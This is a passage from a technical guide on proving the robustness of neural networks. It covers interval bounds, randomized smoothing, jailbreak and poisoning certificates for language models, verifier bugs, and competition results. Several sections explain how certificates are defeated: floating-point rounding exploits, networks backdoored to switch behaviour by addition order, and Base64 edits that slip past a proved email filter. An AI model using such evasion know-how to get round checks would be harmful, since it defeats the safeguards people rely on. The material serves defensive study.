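If each input can move by up to 0.10, $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is at least $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ and at most $1.1 - 0.4 = 0.7$, and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ has the same range. The margin is lowest when $h_1$ is small and $h_2$ is large, so it can't fall below $2 \times 0.3 - 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.1$. This bound is positive, which proves robustness at radius 0.10.

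At radius 0.15, both hidden units range from 0.2 to 0.8, and the bound is $2 \times 0.2 - 0.8 + 0.2 = -0.2$. No input has a margin this low, because $h_1$ reaches its minimum only when $x_1 = 0.85$ and $h_2$ reaches its maximum only when $x_1 = 1.15$. Interval bound propagation does not account for both units sharing the same $x_1$. The true minimum margin is 0.1, at $x_1 = 0.85$ and $x_2 = 0.65$.

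| Radius | Lower bound from intervals | True minimum of the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Proved |
| 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Undecided, although the property is true |
| 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Undecided from the intervals; refuted by the input (0.8, 0.7) |

For any radius $r$ up to 0.25, the interval bound is $0.7 - 6r$ and the true minimum is $0.7 - 4r$. The network is therefore robust at every radius below 0.175, but the interval bound proves this only below about 0.117. Someone who took "undecided" to mean "not robust" would underestimate the safe radius by a third.

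### Dividing the problem into cases

A verifier can tighten a bound by splitting the range of inputs and bounding each piece separately. At radius 0.15, $x_1$ runs from 0.85 to 1.15. On the upper half of that range, the interval bound is 0.1, so the property holds there. On the lower half, the bound is −0.05, so the property is still undecided there. Splitting the lower half at 0.925 gives bounds of 0.025 and 0.1. All three pieces have positive bounds, and together they cover every allowed input, so the verifier has proved the property.

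This method, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier has proved robustness for every piece or found a counterexample in one. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so Kekatos and colleagues list complete verification as a technique for small networks.

Verifiers can also reduce the need for splitting through linear bound propagation, which tracks how each hidden unit depends on the inputs. At radius 0.15, neither ReLU ever receives a negative number, so the margin simplifies to $x_1 - 3x_2 + 1.2$, and the verifier can find its exact minimum over the allowed inputs, 0.1, without splitting. When a ReLU might receive either positive or negative numbers, the verifier has to enclose that ReLU between straight lines, and the bound becomes loose again. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2026, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, combine linear bound propagation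 with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

For one of the competition's test sets, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make proofs easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy. The sum is the highest possible robust accuracy, assuming the verifier settled every case that didn't time out.

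| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
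| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

A timeout means that 1,000 seconds passed without a proof or a counterexample, so the case is undecided. Certified accuracy doesn't count it as robust, which is sensible for a guarantee but misleading when comparing networks. At radius 2/255, the standard CNN-7 has a certified accuracy almost six points higher than the wide one, but the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts. The wide network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, which includes the standard network's entire range. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so the table doesn't establish which network is more robust in any of the three.

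Certified accuracy is also hard to compare with the figures on attack leaderboards, because a certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, about twice the CNN-7's certified 35.49%. The CNN-7's robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%, while the leaderboard figure shows only that the RobustBench classifier's is at most 73.71%.

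Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and the time limit. Kaulen picked 60 of these cases for the competition, ten from each network. α,β-CROWN had settled 42 of them within 1,000 seconds, and the other 18 had timed out. In the competition, where the limits averaged six minutes per case, it settled 38, proving 27 and refuting 11. Vibecheck proved 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing. The networks' certified accuracy on these 60 cases would therefore range from zero with SuperSimple to 45% with α,β-CROWN.

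A network's size is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. The competition's largest image classifier has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. But the properties in that test set start from changes to a single pixel, which are much easier to cover than changes to a whole image.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from the original one, which is called the base classifier, without analysing the network's internal calculations. Given an image, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often to copies of the image with Gaussian noise added to every pixel.

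Suppose that the base classifier gives the top class with probability at least $p$ on noisy copies of an image, where $p$ is above one half, and that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $p = 0.9$ it is about 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.64. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.64 can move 1,000 pixel values by about 5 steps each on a scale of 0 to 255.

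The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them may cross into another class. For a change of length $d$, the top class keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a change of length 0.4 can lower the top class's probability to about 0.68. A change of length 0.64 can lower it to 0.5, where another class may be equally probable. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size.

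In practice, nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability at 99.9% confidence, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If about 90,300 of those 100,000 get the top class, the bound is 0.9. If the bound isn't above 0.5, the procedure abstains. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds.

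On 500 ImageNet photographs, smoothed classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy, from 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0. Given the sample size, the 49% figure has a sampling uncertainty of about 4 percentage points either way.

One row of the published results lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with $\sigma = 0.5$, which can't be right. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is $0.001^{1/100000}$, or about 0.99993, and the largest certifiable radius is about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9. The entry for $\sigma$ is probably a mistake, which a reviewer could easily miss without the formula.

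The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, so a company that runs the base network alone has no guarantee. In use, the smoothed classifier votes over a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains when the vote is close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote close. The theorem guarantees that the ideal smoothed classifier's answer won't change within that radius, but it doesn't guarantee that the running version will answer.

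Smoothing certificates also cover a different set of perturbations from the one used for the competition's image classifiers. If an attacker moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has a length of about 1.74, well outside a radius of 0.64. If every value moves by the same amount, that radius covers moves of up to about 2.9/255.

### Certificates for language models

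A sentence can't change by 0.01 the way a pixel can, so Gaussian smoothing doesn't carry over directly to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead randomly removes parts of the user's query. The developer's standing instructions and the template around the conversation stay fixed, because the application needs them intact. The certificate therefore assumes the attack is in the query. A claim of robustness to hidden instructions that reach the model by another route needs separate evidence.

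Other certificates cover changes that preserve meaning. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, address attacks such as synonym substitution. They found that earlier methods needed a lot of computation for repeated sampling and gave loose bounds because they didn't check whether the altered texts still made sense. Their method filters the altered texts by meaning. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) covers random changes to a prompt with no attacker. It also distinguishes certificates for individual prompts from guarantees about a population of prompts.

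Some certificates depend on an assumption that only tests can support. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) identifies SmoothLLM as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. The proof assumes that an attack is "$k$-unstable", meaning it stops working once at least $k$ of its characters have changed.

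Suppose there are 11 copies, and each has an 80% chance of receiving enough changes. If the assumption holds and those changes always defeat the attack, the probability that a majority of copies defeat it is at least 98.8%. If the attack instead survives those changes a quarter of the time, each copy may have only a 60% chance of defeating it, and the majority's probability falls to about 75%. The calculation is correct in both cases, but the first result is wrong for a system that faces the second kind of attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces the strict assumption with a probabilistic one that allows for some surviving attacks. This still requires an estimate of how often attacks survive, which the record should list as an assumption, along with the tests behind it.

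A proof of robustness can also cover changes to the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies generated text, including an agent's calls to software tools, against an attacker who tampers with training examples. A model certified against tampered training data may still fail when a user rewords a prompt, and vice versa.

Verifiers that analyse the network itself have handled only small pieces of language systems. The competition's language test set, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The test's designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two leading verifiers settled all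 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662.

Neither result translates directly into a claim about sentences, because a counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence produces, and a proof covers a new rewording only if the rewording's 30 numbers also fall inside the box. The proof also does not cover how the larger model calculates those numbers.

The competition also included two image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind most language models. Their designers kept them small enough to verify, with two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Smoothing can be applied to a model of that size without access to its internals, but it needs many runs per prompt, and the certificate covers only the chosen kind of change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* treats jailbreaks spread over several conversation turns as a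 distinct threat, and cites work in which psychological manipulation across turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points.

### Inputs that nobody certified

The image certificates described so far are local, since each covers the neighbourhood of one input. Global robustness would require the same guarantee around every possible input. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, show that no useful classifier of continuous inputs can have it. A path between two inputs that the classifier puts in different classes can be divided into steps shorter than the guarantee's radius. The answer must change during at least one step, and the classifier isn't robust at either end of that step.

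Their smallest example classifies a single number and switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. At the training point 0.7, changes of up to about 0.0054 leave the class the same, but at the switching point even the smallest change can alter it. They also tested five image networks. For three of them, a verifier took under a minute each to find two inputs at most 0.001 apart that the network classified differently. The other two runs reached their one-hour limit.

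Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that certificates at sampled inputs can't show that a classifier is robust, so the competition's practice of sampling from datasets is flawed. They are right about any paper that proves robustness at 6,604 test images and then calls the network "certifiably robust", but the certificates remain true. Global robustness of this kind isn't desirable, because some handwritten digits lie halfway between a 1 and a 7, and the classifier's answer has to change somewhere among them. The pairs their verifier found also needn't resemble any real photograph.

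One reply is to treat the test images as a random sample. A certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images then supports the claim that the verifier would succeed on between 65% and 67% of images drawn in the same way. Izza and Marques-Silva object that the true distribution is uncertain, inputs may drift away from it, and unlikely inputs are still possible. These objections apply to every test on sampled data and don't make the estimate worthless. But the estimate fails completely if the attacker can choose the starting image as well as the change, because the attacker will then pick an image without a certificate.

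A second reply is to certify each input as it arrives. If the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within radius 0.64 of the image received, and an attacker altered the original by less than that, the classifier would have given the original the same answer. The certificate applies to that particular image, so it doesn't matter how well the test images represent it. The certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, and certification takes nearly two minutes per photograph, which is too slow for many uses.

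Classifiers can also abstain near the boundary between classes. Izza and Marques-Silva discuss training a classifier to flag inputs where it can't guarantee robustness. The guarantee can then hold for all other inputs, but a classifier that flags most inputs would be of little use, so the record needs to include the percentage of inputs it flags.

For small control systems, verifiers can sometimes cover every input that matters. In one of the competition's test sets, verifiers must determine whether safety properties hold throughout a bounded range of states, each described by two to six numbers. Several verifiers settled all 12 cases, proving 6 and refuting 6. The impossibility result doesn't apply, because these properties don't require the output to stay the same around every point. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that separates realistic images from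 the rest, so proofs about image classifiers still cover only inputs near particular images.

### Fields to record

These fields supplement the evidence record for any proved claim. The last column shows the entries for the standard CNN-7 at radius 2/255.

| Field | What to write down | Entry for the CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | The exact network, smoothed classifier or component | The CNN-7 itself, without smoothing |
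| Property | What stays true under every allowed change | The correct class keeps the highest score |
| Inputs covered | Named inputs, a region or all inputs, and who chose them | 6,604 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Perturbation set | The kind of change, how its size is measured, and the radius | Each pixel value moves by at most 2/255 |
| Method | The verifier, and whether it is sound and complete | α,β-CROWN: linear bound propagation with branch and bound |
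| Time limit | Per input, with the hardware if stated | 1,000 seconds per image |
| Outcomes | Numbers proved, refuted and undecided, with initial errors listed separately | 6,604 proved; 658 timeouts; the other 2,738 include 1,646 that it misclassified from the start |
| Chance of error | The stated probability, and whether it applies to each input or to all together | None; the method doesn't rely on random samples |
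| Assumptions that need tests | Any premise about attacks or data, and the evidence for it | None for the certificates; random sampling of images for any wider claim |
| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy of the same system on unaltered inputs | 83.54% |

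## Where a proof stops short of the running system

A proof of robustness applies to a network as a mathematical object, but people use a program that runs on particular hardware inside a larger system. The proof may not protect that program, because the verifier may have a bug or the program may round numbers in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The perturbation set may also omit changes that users care about, and the rest of the system may fail even if the network behaves as proved.

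### Faulty verifiers

A verifier whose method is sound on paper can still report false proofs if its code is unsound, and these are hard to detect unless someone finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every case in a test set of small image transformers. No entrant found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an outside solver that Marabou used.

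*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on problems with known answers. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify points planted near certain inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. Verifiers often run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, so a planted counterexample tests the proof only if the attack misses it. Attacks find confident errors more easily, so they trained the networks to misclassify each planted point by only a narrow margin. They then discarded every case that AutoAttack or a long gradient attack could break, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. They also included cases without planted points so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

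Three verifiers "proved" properties that the planted points contradict:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs by α,β-CROWN | False proofs by NeuralSAT | False proofs by Marabou (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2, 3-channel input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.5, 1-channel input | 9 | 9 or 6 | 9 or 3 | 0 |
| Tanh units, radius 0.2, 3-channel input | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
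| Transformer, radius 0.2, 1-channel input | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Transformer, radius 0.2, 3-channel input | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Some cells have two numbers because the count depends on whether the verifier split the problem by hidden units or by inputs. Zhou and colleagues report percentages, so "100%" means one case in the first row and ten in the last. Over all 206 cases, Marabou gave 29 false proofs and the other two verifiers gave at most 10 each.

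A fourth tool, PyRAT, gave no false proofs, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou, though neither could handle the transformers. Finding no false proofs is weak evidence of soundness if the verifier rarely proves anything, because a tool that always runs out of time never gives a false proof. On the ordinary cases for the simplest convolutional design, PyRAT proved 25% within the 100-second limit and α,β-CROWN proved up to 45%.

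The average-pooling errors all occurred because auto_LiRPA, a software library that computes bounds, treated two separate settings as equal. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. One setting is the window's width, and the other is its stride, the distance it moves each time. For the row 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 and a window three values wide, the layer outputs 0 and 6 with a stride of 3, but 0, 2, 4 and 6 with a stride of 1. When the width and stride differed, auto_LiRPA computed bounds for a layer that the network didn't have, and it gave no warning.

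Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT relied on this library, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases with the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. A network certified with the faulty version needs to be verified again if its window and stride differ. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, though its developers suspected its connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

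### Error counts from the 2026 competition

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result. The table shows the winner and the four tools with the most:

| Verifier | Cases solved | Incorrect results | Main source of the incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 3,164 | 1 | A version of the hidden-counterexample test |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | A synthetic test set with known answers |
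| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | The language test set (54) |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | The language test set (86) |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | The language test set (661) |

Ladner and colleagues label this count "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. It combines false proofs with cases in which a tool reported a property as false but supplied no valid counterexample. Only false proofs endanger someone who relies on a certificate. Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation, never received credit for a counterexample. It received 661 penalties in the language test set, which contains 662 false properties, so it may have correctly reported properties as false without supplying valid counterexamples. The totals don't show whether it did, but a reviewer could check the result files that the organisers have published for each tool.

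The count can also be too low, because a false proof is penalized only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in the transformer test set, while the winner proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have been better at these networks, or it may have repeated Marabou's failure of 2023. It had 10 incorrect results in other test sets, so its 200 proofs need an independent check.

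Some verifiers can write out their reasoning as a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the toy network in the previous section, such a proof would list the three pieces of the input range and the lower bound for each. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover the whole range and that every bound is correct and positive. A bug in the verifier could then produce a false certificate only if the checker missed the resulting error. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a long-term goal.

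### Rounding in the running network

Even a flawless proof about exact numbers may not hold for the running program. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. It can store $2^{24}$, which is 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 gives a number halfway between the two, which the computer rounds back down to $2^{24}$:

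$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{in single precision} \\ 1 & \text{in double precision} \end{cases}$$

Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so it has room for the extra 1. The order of the steps matters too, since single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts $2^{24}$ from itself before adding the 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to break robustness certificates from the verifier MIPVerify. They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to causing a misclassification. From there, they made random adjustments of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value at a time to try to make the running network give a wrong answer. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered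 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network calculations. One fast method of computing convolutions, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard searched for borderline images, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of certificates are false. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the darkened ones, so the looser bounds prevented false proofs here. It failed only on a network that Jia and Rinard designed to defeat it. They also reject the simple fix of proving robustness at radius 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the verifier's error is smaller than the difference.

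Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this isn't enough. Suppose part of a network adds 1, 1, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$. A verifier working from left to right in single precision gets exactly 2 without rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2, which is correct for the ideal network. A processor that starts with $2^{24}$ and then adds the 1s loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0, which lies outside the bounds. Szász and colleagues show that if the running system may add numbers in any order, some input and some order of calculation will always give an output outside the verifier's interval bounds.

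The order of addition varies with the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together. Szász and colleagues built a digit classifier with a hidden unit that detects this order and switches the classifier to wrong answers. On the same type of processor, its accuracy was 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten. They also built networks that respond to numerical precision or to rarer orders, and tested eight verifiers on them. All eight verifiers missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest one triggered by order, but that order-triggered backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

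These networks were sabotaged, so they give little idea of how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies both sabotaged and ordinary networks. The certifier it tests uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves, and accepts an input if its margin is greater than $L$ times the radius. The certifier calculates in exact fractions, and a formal proof covers it.

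Murray still found false certificates for three ordinarily trained networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the certified test images found none at the standard radii of 0.141 or more. Murray then added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors in floating point. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly and kept 9,549 certificates, but the search found counterexamples to 24 of them. It also found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9%, for a CIFAR-10 network altered in a similar way. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

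### Repairs for rounding

One repair is to include rounding in the theorem. Suppose rounding can move the margin by at most $E$ anywhere within the radius $\varepsilon$. A simplified version of Murray's check is then

$$\text{computed margin} > L\varepsilon + 2E$$

with one $E$ for the original input and one for the altered input. If $L\varepsilon$ is 0.60 and the computed margin is 0.61, the certificate survives when $E$ is 0.00001 but not when it is 0.01. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and the stricter check cost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. It handles only fully connected networks with ReLU units, and its Python code has no formal proof of its own.

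The same repair works for the invented email filter, whose theorem requires a score more than 0.30 from the threshold. For an email of 1,000 characters, the filter adds about 1,000 weights of at most 0.05 each. In single precision, the rounding error of that sum is at most about $1{,}000 \times 2^{-24} \times 50$, or 0.003, in whatever order the weights are added. A distance of more than 0.306 is therefore enough for the guarantee to hold despite rounding, and the developers would need to recount the 820 certified emails using this limit.

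Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another solution. The filter's developers could round every weight to a multiple of 0.0001 and add the weights as whole numbers. Such sums are exact in any order if they stay within the computer's range, so the limit of 0.30 would hold for the rounded weights. A third option is to fix the precision, rounding and order of every operation in the running filter, and have the verifier follow the same steps. This is harder on graphics processors, which often change the order between runs.

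Rounding also complicates the verification competition, because a counterexample may lie on the edge of the allowed changes. Earlier rules accepted points slightly outside the limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, the organisers required every submitted input to stay exactly within the limits, then ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had reported a proof lost points. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that submitted the input still got full points, but tools that had reported a proof lost none. The standard software rounds too, so Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise that makes borderline verdicts repeatable.

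### When the specification misses the real change

A proof can be correct, and use the right arithmetic, but not cover the changes the running system will meet. One of the competition's test sets, MetaRoom, covers slight movements of a robot's camera as it looks at an object indoors. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. But Ladner and colleagues give examples of a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and a robot rolling over the edge of a carpet would move its camera much further.

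The distances may be so small because of how the test set describes camera movement. As the camera slides along a line, each of the image's 5,376 pixel values varies over some range. The specification covers every combination of values within those ranges, including images that no camera position produces. A proof for this larger set also holds for the real camera views, but a counterexample may be one of the impossible images. Longer movements widen the ranges, which makes proofs harder and impossible images more common.

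The box drawn around a sentence's rewordings in the language test set can also be too small to include a customer's own wording. A reviewer can measure how often this happens by having people write new versions of the sentence. If 70 out of 100 new versions fall inside the box, the proof covers about 70% of such rewordings, with a sampling uncertainty of about 9 percentage points either way. The covered share is a measured claim, even though the result inside the box is proved.

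Researchers can also learn the perturbation set from data. One benchmark for handwritten digits uses a second network to generate slanted versions of each digit, and the theorem covers every version that network can produce within a certain range. α,β-CROWN and five other tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and refuting 8. The learned set comes closer to real handwriting than changing every pixel by a fixed amount, but it adds the assumption that the generated slants resemble the ones people write. Only a comparison with real handwriting can test that assumption.

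The required behaviour can be too weak as well. In one test set for object detection, the network passes if at least one of its boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence, so a detector that also reported a pedestrian who wasn't there would pass.

### The system around the network

The object-detection proofs also cover only the network's raw output, which other software must turn into a final list of objects. A car's braking system would act on that list, so an error in the later software could cause an accident even if the theorem is true. The designers replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier, so the proofs don't apply to the original detector.

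The proof for the invented email filter covers any change to one character of the text that the filter reads. But email programs often encode messages, and in a common encoding called Base64, one transmitted character can hold parts of two neighbouring characters of the text. Changing that transmitted character can therefore alter two characters of the text, which affects four trigrams instead of three and can move the score by up to 0.40, beyond the proved limit of 0.30. The theorem is still true, but an attacker who edits the encoded message can make changes it doesn't cover. The assistant might also read attachments that never pass through the filter.

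For some systems, developers can bring more of these parts into the theorem. The competition's test set for control systems, cersyve, combines the controller, the safety condition, and a formula for how the controlled system moves into one network for the verifier. A proof then covers their interaction throughout the stated range of conditions. The proof still depends on the formula, so the real machine can behave differently if the formula leaves out something like a worn brake or a delayed sensor reading. Where no formula is available, developers can test the complete system and record the result as a separate measured claim.

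### Are the proofs still worth having?

Szász and colleagues conclude that every leading verifier they know of fails to guarantee the safety of running networks, and Jia and Rinard say that a verifier that mishandles rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks. Proofs may still be useful in practice despite these gaps, because every proof about a physical system has assumptions, and engineers can list and check them.

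A company that downloads a network from a stranger should give little weight to a certificate that ignores rounding, because the stranger could have hidden a backdoor or inflated the rounding errors. The risk is much lower for a company that trained its own network. Murray found no false certificates at standard radii for ordinary test images, and the 2026 winner had one incorrect result against 3,164 solved cases. Jia and Rinard's attack also matters less if the attacker can choose the starting image, because 55.27% of the test images for their CIFAR-10 network had no certificate to break. The attack matters more for a system that accepts an input only after certifying it.

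The sceptic has a stronger case on the specification and the surrounding system. If a proof covers camera movements of only a hundredth of a millimetre, fixing the verifier or its arithmetic won't extend it to realistic movements. The literature here gives examples of such gaps but doesn't count how often they cause certified systems to fail in use. Listing a proof's assumptions doesn't make them true, and the list may be incomplete. The list for a theorem about characters, for example, could easily omit Base64. Proofs are still worth having for the changes they cover, but a claim about the running system is only as well supported as the weakest assumption it needs, and often that assumption is supported by only a few tests or no evidence.

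### Lines to add to the record

Each gap between the proof and the running system needs its own line in the evidence record, showing which class of evidence supports the assumption made there. The entries below are for the email filter's proved claim about single-character edits.

| Assumption | What to write down | Entry for the email filter | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier is correct | Name and version, known bugs, and any independent check of the proofs | The developers' own script compares scores with the threshold; nobody else has checked it | Unevaluated |
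| The arithmetic matches | Precision, software and hardware in the proof and in use, and any allowance for rounding | Single precision; rounding error of at most 0.003 per score, so the required distance rises to 0.306 | Proved, for emails of up to about 1,000 characters |
| The specification covers the changes that matter | The changes users care about, next to the ones in the theorem | Users care about prompt injection; the theorem covers edits to one character | Unevaluated; the 6% attack success rate belongs to a separate measured claim |
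| The surrounding system preserves the guarantee | Every step before and after the component, and any route around it | Base64 decoding can turn one edit into two; attachments may bypass the filter | Contradicted for edits to encoded messages; unevaluated for attachments |

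## Combining results from many studies

A reviewer who has filled in an evidence record for every claim may have dozens of records about one question, such as whether filters stop prompt injection. The studies that bear on a question form its body of evidence. Readers want a single answer, but an average of the results is often meaningless in robustness research because the studies cover different changes and assume different attackers, and some give upper bounds on the true robustness while others give lower bounds.

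### Averages that describe no system

The standard CNN-7 classifier trained for a radius of 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at that radius. Another CNN-7, trained for 8/255, has a certified accuracy of 35.49% at its own radius. The average, 50.8%, is not the certified accuracy of either network at either radius. It also isn't an estimate for the midpoint, 5/255, because the two figures come from different networks.

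A fair comparison needs a common radius, and a reviewer can sometimes make one from published results without running new experiments. A proof at 8/255 also covers every smaller change, so the network trained for 8/255 has a certified accuracy of at least 35.49% at 2/255. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 can't exceed 57.19%, its accuracy on unaltered images. The network trained for 2/255 has a robust accuracy of at least 66.04% at that radius, so it is more robust to changes of that size. The published results don't show which network is more robust at 8/255.

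Averaging certified accuracies with accuracies under attack mixes lower bounds on robust accuracy with upper bounds. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 35.49%, and the top classifier on RobustBench has an accuracy of 73.71% under attack. Their average, 54.6%, is neither kind of bound. A reviewer has to average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. The CNN-7's robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. The leaderboard gives no lower bound for its top classifier, so the reviewer has to use zero. The average robust accuracy of the two networks is therefore between 17.7% and 55.3%, which puts 54.6% near the top of the range.

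An average over several kinds of attack is also misleading if the attacker can choose among them. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and the worst case when leading image classifiers face several kinds of change. This is one researcher's test of his own software, so the size of the gap needs confirmation. His literature review also shows why reviewers should take figures from the original papers. He writes that the AutoAttack suite exposed overestimates of more than 10 points in most of the 50-odd defences it was run on, but Croce and Hein found a drop that large for only 13.

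### Counting papers for and against

Some reviews count the papers that support a claim instead of averaging their results. Suppose six papers each try 50 published attacks on a defence, and one attack succeeds in each paper. A seventh team designs its own attacks and succeeds in 900 of 2,000 attempts. The count is six to one in favour of the defence, but only the seventh paper tested attacks designed specifically to break it. If the claim is that no allowed change can cause a failure, a single valid counterexample disproves it, however many papers found none.

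Counting significant results can also hide a real benefit. Suppose five small studies each run 40 attacks without a defence and 40 with it, and in each study the defence lowers successes from 20 to 14. None of the five differences is statistically significant at the 5% level, so a reviewer who counts significant results finds no support for the defence. Across all five studies, 100 of 200 attacks succeed without the defence and 70 of 200 succeed with it. If the defence did nothing and the attacks were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2 times in 1,000.

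### Studies that share their parts

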